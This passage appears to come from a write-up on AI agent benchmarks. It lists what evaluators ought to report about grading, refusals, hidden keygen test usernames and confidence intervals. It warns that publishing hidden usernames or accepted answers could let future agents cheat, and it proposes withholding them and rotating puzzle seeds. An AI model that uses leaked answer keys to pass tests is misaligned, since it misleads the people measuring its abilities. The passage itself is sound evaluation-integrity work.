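- **Attempts and feedback.** Whether pass@k counts whole runs or submissions within a run, and what the agent learned after a refusal.
- **Keygen tests.** How many hidden usernames the grader used and how the evaluator chose them.
- **Tests of the grader.** Which valid alternatives, near misses and decoys the evaluator tried, and the results.
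- **Disagreements.** How many accepted answers differed from the key, how many refusals a person reviewed, and how many marks changed.
- **Runs without a verdict.** How many there were for each model, and whether the score leaves them out or counts them as failures.
- **Uncertainty and version.** A confidence interval for each score, and the version of the grader that produced it.

Some of this information could help future agents cheat, particularly the hidden usernames and the accepted answers. Evaluators can withhold those and still publish the counts, the method and the test results. David and Gervais suggest that future leaderboards could change or hide the seeds that generate the puzzles. Evaluators should also keep every submission in its original bytes, so that readers who doubt the marking can run the programs again.
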